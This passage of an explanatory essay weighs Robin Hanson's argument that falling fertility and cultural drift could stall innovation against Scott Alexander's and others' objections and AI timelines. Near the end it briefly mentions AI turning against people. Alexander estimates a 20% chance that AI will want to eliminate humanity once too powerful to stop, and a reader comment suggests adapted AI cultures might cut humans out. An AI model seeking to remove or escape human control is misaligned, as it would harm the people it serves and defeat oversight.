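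Ivan suspected that the argument was circular, because Hanson wants to save a dying culture in order to preserve some of the values that are causing it to die. "Maladaptive" means only that a trait tends to reduce a group's survival or reproduction, so calling a norm maladaptive does not show that people should give it up. Hanson advises people to choose the few things they value most and combine them with habits that help a culture last. He would choose open intellectual inquiry. He describes the Amish and Haredim as good, reliable people, but says they do not share that value.

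### Can people correct the drift themselves?

Hanson considers two good reasons a culture can change without waiting for selection. Circumstances may change, as when contraception removed one argument for strict sexual rules, or people may learn that an old rule does not serve their deeper goals. He answers that it is usually hard to identify what anyone newly discovered before a moral change. He adds that selection tested what earlier people did, not the principles their descendants now draw from it, so a society that drops an old practice because it conflicts with a principle is trying something untested.

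Hanson accepts that such reasoning can work. Nobody had experienced nuclear war, but people could infer from their wish to stay alive that they should avoid one. Low fertility looks similar, because anyone can see how it threatens a culture's survival. His objection here is practical. China's leaders know fertility is too low and have unusual power over their society, yet he sees them doing nothing on the scale required.

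Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, also doubt that a smaller population would innovate much less. In an interview that Ivan quotes, Boyd said he would worry about a population of 100,000, but not about one in the billions. Hanson thinks Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

### Other explanations for low fertility

Economists who study birth rates agree with Hanson about some of the immediate causes. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) conclude that changing norms around work, parenting, gender roles and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life. This fits Hanson's list of cultural trends, but it does not show that weak selection caused them.

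Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economist who won the Nobel prize in 2023, comes closer to contradicting Hanson, who blames norms that changed too freely. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin 2025) attributes the declines from the 1970s to the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy and a mismatch between what men and women want. Men often benefit from keeping traditions that women benefit from dropping. If women with careers do not expect men to change, some have no children and others delay, often for too long. On this account, fertility fell partly because some norms changed too slowly.

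In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) blames modernity, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. This would explain without cultural drift why fertility has fallen in poor and middle-income countries as well as rich ones. Hanson could answer that stronger selection would have favoured cultures that coped with those pressures. The Amish example can't show whether modernity or drift is the cause, because the Amish keep out cars, phones and the internet along with modern norms.

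In a recorded conversation with Hanson on fertility, the American writer Brink Lindsey agreed with much of what Hanson said but doubted that low fertility is a cause rather than a consequence. Hanson's cultural theory is partly consistent with Lindsey's position, since it treats low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift.

### From restoring selection to steering culture

Hanson discussed four remedies with Rutt in 2024 and liked none of them much. People could join an insular subculture. Societies could slow cultural change and test new norms on a small scale, or even return to the values of a society that seemed to work, such as England in 1700. A world authority could manage culture as executives manage a firm, but if that failed, no rival world could replace ours. Or the world could tolerate communities with very different rules on marriage, gender and schooling. These communities would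 have to limit contact with one another to stay different.

With Ivan, he added two more ways to restore variety. Societies could encourage ten or a hundred times as many new cults, because so few become lasting insular subcultures. Markets could also take over decisions that shared norms now control. His most extreme example is for-profit orphanages that raise children and sell them when they turn 18. This would be abhorrent, even though it might well raise the birth rate, and he notes that laws against slavery forbid it.

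His preferred remedy in that interview was futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people choose a goal and prediction markets guide policy choices. Because few voters would make large sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, he suggests a goal that they might treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people live in space as soon as possible. Voters would also have to let the government deliberately change their culture, which Hanson expects many in the West to resist. He argues that human-level AI would not remove the need for a remedy, because it would take its norms from human culture and could drift too.

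Ivan noticed that each of these exits is blocked by some cherished norm, and wondered whether that could be an accident. Hanson thinks it could be, because hostility to cults and other big departures from custom made sense when the world changed slowly and had many cultures, and became an obstacle only when those conditions changed.

He has since narrowed his list. *The End Of Culture* rejects fragmentation and a return to the harsh conditions of the past as terrible or infeasible. He now wants to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". *Directed Culture Trials*, from October 2026, opens with a warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling until people find a way to adapt without mass death or fragmentation. His own evidence from business counts against steering, because managers with more power and stronger incentives than any government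 usually fail to reform their firms' cultures. When they fail, another firm can replace theirs.

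## 2022 to 2026: Scott Alexander's objections and whether AI will come first

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects other changes to overtake falling fertility long before it does much harm. He argued this in August 2022 in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. The essay does not name Hanson and came out a year before his main posts on innovation, but it addresses many of the same issues.

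Alexander calls the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false". He expects world population to grow for another 80 years, mainly because of sub-Saharan Africa, and to stay above its 2022 level for centuries. Rich countries that welcome immigrants would keep growing. China would shrink from 1.4 billion people to 800 million by 2100, which is still more than the roughly 500 million it had in the early twentieth century. People would probably retire later as populations aged. A shortage of workers would raise wages and encourage labour-saving inventions, and he thinks it odd to fear both a labour shortage and mass unemployment caused by machines. He accepts a disputed claim that average intelligence will fall because educated people have fewer children, but estimates the loss at only about 2.5 IQ points by 2100.

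His population forecast now looks too high. The UN expects a peak in the mid-2080s, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect one of 9 billion around 2056. If population halved every 60 years after that 9 billion peak, it would return to its 2022 level of 8 billion in about ten years, although a real decline would start more gradually.

### Would innovation slow down anyway?

Alexander cites research suggesting that the number of researchers has grown about tenfold since the early 1900s while science has moved no faster. The easy discoveries were made first, so he infers that without more researchers, science would become about ten times slower each century. Innovation in 2100 might then run at 10% of its present rate, and a 30% fall in population would lower that to 7%. He finds it hard to worry about such a small difference, though he says the tenfold figure is probably far off.

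He and Hanson agree here more than their conclusions suggest, since both think growth has been making up for the loss of easy ideas. Tenfold growth in a century is 2.3% a year, close to the 3% a year that Jones's main example requires. But Alexander assumes that discoveries get harder as time passes, while in Jones's model they get harder as people make them. When research slows down in Jones's model, it also uses up the easy discoveries more slowly. With a constant number of researchers, the rate of progress after t years, as a share of today's, is

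1 / (1 + 0.023t).

This gives 30% after a century, which is three times Alexander's figure. The table shows the same model's results for two kinds of population decline, assuming researchers remain a constant share of the population.

| Years from now | Constant population | Falls 30% in the first century, then constant | Halves every 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 24% | 13% |
| 200 | 18% | 15% | 4% |
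| 300 | 13% | 11% | 1% |

Alexander is roughly right about how little a single fall of 30% matters. But his argument doesn't hold if the fall continues past 2100, because it would eventually reduce progress far more than the loss of easy ideas does.

His calculation is more pessimistic than Hanson's. If science slowed tenfold every century, all future progress would equal only 43 years of progress at today's pace, even if population never shrank. Innovation would still pause, but falling fertility would be a minor cause.

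### "2100 is not a real year"

Alexander foresaw that readers would ask about 2200 or 2300. He replied that his "real argument" is that 2100 is too far away to think about. If nothing else kills everyone first, he expects a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless. He thought AI would probably cause it, and that if AI did not, genetic engineering for higher intelligence would. He put the chance that neither would at 5 to 10%, and declined to think much about "this weird sliver of probability space".

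Hanson's innovation pause falls within that 5 to 10% chance. This makes it unlikely, but low odds don't justify ignoring the possibility of centuries of stagnation.

Genetic engineering is also a weaker safeguard than AI. Engineered children would take about 25 years to grow up, and greater intelligence would make each researcher more productive, but the number of researchers would still fall. Like better institutions, a one-off gain in intelligence would only postpone the pause. Intelligence would have to keep rising to prevent it.

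In an appendix to the essay, Alexander supposes that present trends continue anyway. By 2250 the United States would have 450 million Amish, 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million other people. He says the Amish double every 20 years, but his total implies a doubling time of about 22. At 20 years, they would pass 430 million around 2226. The projection supports his claim that humanity will not die out, but it gives little reason to expect innovation to continue, since nearly half of that population would belong to a group that avoids much of modern technology.

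### Why Hanson expects AI to be late

The main disagreement is about when AI will arrive. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2023 that it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause.

Hanson had explained his doubts in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he said such AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Impressive demonstrations had set off earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and he saw no sign that the latest one was different.

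He also argued that innovation mostly consists of many small advances. If human-level AI needed a single breakthrough, expected in about 200 years, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year. If it needed thousands of small steps and researchers were only halfway there, the chance of finishing in the next few years would be much lower. Many researchers gave dates 40 or 50 years away, but Hanson distrusted those estimates. Survey respondents who were asked when most people would lose their jobs gave dates about twice as far away.

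Hanson wrote *When will computers be smarter than humans?* when the language model GPT-3 was making news. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. Demonstrations similar to GPT-3's had persuaded him to leave physics for AI research in 1983, and he says he learned his lesson. He prefers to look at what the world pays for. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI, whose share has risen very slowly.

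Much of his argument depends on that median. In 2023 the year 2150 was 127 years away, and he expected only 58 to 92 years' worth of innovation before and during the decline. By his own numbers, AI will probably not arrive before innovation stalls. Someone who accepts his whole account of population and growth but expects AI by 2050 should not expect a pause.

Hanson agrees that human-level AI would transform growth. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but factories cannot make workers, and people take decades to double in number. Once factories can make AIs as cheap to rent as human workers, he expects the economy to double every few months.

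Hanson was still doubtful in 2026. In an interview with Info-Tech, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that excitement about AI has surged roughly every thirty years for over a century and that the present boom is probably "not the last one". He accepts that it could be the last, and recommends insurance against losing one's job to a robot.

The failure of earlier booms is fair evidence against the next one, but weaker evidence once customers pay for the work. Alexander points out in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage. Hanson prefers to measure AI's progress by revenue, so this growth counts as early progress by his standard.

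### Would AI cure cultural drift?

Hanson told Info-Tech that AI would plausibly solve the fertility problem if governments let AIs multiply as fast as the market would support. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, so he counts a growing population of machines as a continuation of civilisation, though it would not by itself raise the human birth rate.

Drift is harder to cure, because AIs might all share the culture they inherit from humans and might also speed up change.

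In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post that was online by July 2026, Hanson is nevertheless "a bit more optimistic". He thinks competition for profit keeps business practices well adapted, and that drift afflicts the parts of life that people have kept out of the market, such as government and child-rearing. People seem more willing to let capitalism shape the world of AIs than their own. If they allow that, AI cultures that work badly would lose out, and selection would resume.

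He says people could prevent this either by loving AIs and giving them rights that shield them from the market, or by fearing AIs and forcing them to copy human values. He hopes for an attitude between the two.

A reader of the post asked why anyone would want better-adapted AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In a separate comment, a reader objected that "adaptive" has several meanings. A culture of AIs can earn profits and spread while the number of humans keeps falling, and the reader argued that capitalism already lowers human birth rates. Hanson's proposal would keep a civilisation growing, but whether it would preserve what people value about the present one depends on what the market rewards.

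### Where the race stood in 2026

Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe or international pause. Meeting Hanson's deadline also depends on how soon employers put such AI to work. Alexander gives even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. Adding the two medians gives a date around 2044, about a decade before the earliest of the population peaks discussed here.

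Alexander bases this schedule partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The graph shows the length of the tasks that models can complete. He says this length is growing exponentially, at a rate that would bring AI to human level near the early end of his range.

Progress has been especially fast on software work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on fairly difficult tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. The gains are strongest on tasks that need little originality, but Hanson's argument depends on whether AI can come up with new ideas.

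Forecasts have changed quickly. In the same Redwood Research post, the estimated chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to a little under 30%. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take a decade to work properly, but two months later he described a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in his profession.

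Alexander still leaves a 25% chance that AGI will come after 2045, partly because he might be fundamentally wrong. If employers then took another ten years to adopt it, it would not be widely used until after 2055, around the earliest projected peak in population or later. AI that arrived soon after the peak could still prevent the pause, so it would risk missing Hanson's deadline only if the delay were much longer.

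### Growth while some jobs still need people

Economists disagree about how quickly capable AI would speed up growth. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Charles Jones, whose growth theory underlies Hanson's worry, expects a longer wait. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he compares the economy to a chain with weak links. Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, however fast machines improve. Over several decades, AI might automate nearly all of these tasks and raise growth from about 2% a year to more than 5%. Both economists now work at the AI company Anthropic, though Jones finished the article before joining.

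Weak links matter more when population is falling, because fewer people remain to do the tasks that machines cannot. Tyler Cowen (2026), Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, imagines shrinking countries alongside billions of AIs in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*. He expects the financial returns to being human to rise. People would still do work that involves charisma, persuasion or awkward physical tasks.

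In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) also doubted that AGI is a definite point and preferred to speak of a continuum. This suggests a less demanding condition than Hanson's. In Jones's main example, steady progress needs research effort to grow by 3% a year. If the number of researchers halved every 60 years, AI would have to raise each remaining researcher's output by about 4% a year, doubling it every 17 years. AI well short of human level could postpone the pause for as long as it sustained that growth and no weak link held research back.

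The economist Scott Sumner thinks nobody can forecast fertility beyond the arrival of such AI. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he considers three scenarios in which AI slows down, billions of robots have human-level intelligence, or superintelligence arrives. In the robot scenario, entertainment might push birth rates even lower, or cheap help with children might make large families the centre of life. Sumner cannot find a flaw in the pessimists' case on fertility, but the population panics of his youth made him distrust such forecasts.

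Sumner and Alexander both regard the world after AI as unpredictable. Alexander therefore stops worrying about 2100, while Sumner says governments should not budget as if they will win a lottery, even when experts think the odds are excellent. Sumner's advice fits fertility policy better, because children born now will not start work for about two decades, and a society that waits to see whether AI arrives cannot make up the missing births afterwards.

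### What a pause in AI would cost

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that deliberately slowing AI makes his deadline harder to meet. To show how much harder, the table uses his formula to calculate when human-level AI would arrive if the economy grew as usual until 2056 and then halved every 60 years, and if a pause beginning in 2026 stopped all progress towards such AI. The arrival year depends on how many more years' worth of innovation the AI needs.

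| Innovation still needed | No pause | 5-year pause | 10-year pause | 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years' worth | 2034 | 2039 | 2044 | 2095 |
| 24 years' worth | 2050 | 2055 | 2060 | 2202 |
| 44 years' worth | 2075 | 2086 | 2100 | Never |
| 60 years' worth | 2126 | 2160 | 2234 | Never |

The top row corresponds to Alexander's median, and the second to AI that would otherwise arrive mid-century. In both rows, a pause of 5 or 10 years delays AI by about the length of the pause, because the work resumes while the economy is still growing. A 50-year pause delays AI by far more than its own length, because researchers would restart in a shrinking economy that innovates at about half the usual pace and keeps slowing. "Never" means that AI does not arrive before population recovers.

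Short pauses in AI development become harmful only if AI is still far away. If AI arrives in 2150, Hanson's own median forecast, it will come after innovation has stalled even without a pause, so his warning about slowing AI matters most to people whose forecasts fall between his and Alexander's.

The reason for delay is safety. Alexander estimates a 20% chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity once it is too powerful to stop. He thinks a strong safety team with years to work could lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a rushed one. But he guesses that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% risk of self-destruction through biological weapons, 5% through nuclear war and 5% through social decline. Spread evenly, that is half a percentage point a year. To offset these risks, a 5-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI by 2.5 points, and a 10-year pause by 5.

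A 50-year pause would have to cut the risk by 25 points, but the risk is only 20%, so the pause could be worthwhile only if it also prevented other harms, such as a permanent dictatorship. Alexander thinks a pause might do that. He calls pauses of about five years "no-brainers" and expects even a 30-year one to do more good than harm. He favours something closer to a slowdown, in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and limit the pace of training. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years, though the two countries need not use them all.

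Hanson told Info-Tech that he cares more about reliable change than faster change, so he fears rules that outlast their purpose rather than a short delay in itself. He cites nuclear power, a promising technology that regulation kept from achieving much. His greatest worry about the distant future is a world system strong enough to forbid growth. An international pause would need some of the same enforcement powers, and a 5-year pause could last 50 years if nobody managed to end it.

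Hanson would rather wait for AI to cause concrete problems and then regulate them. Alexander sees only an even chance that a frightening accident will happen while people can still stop a hostile AI.
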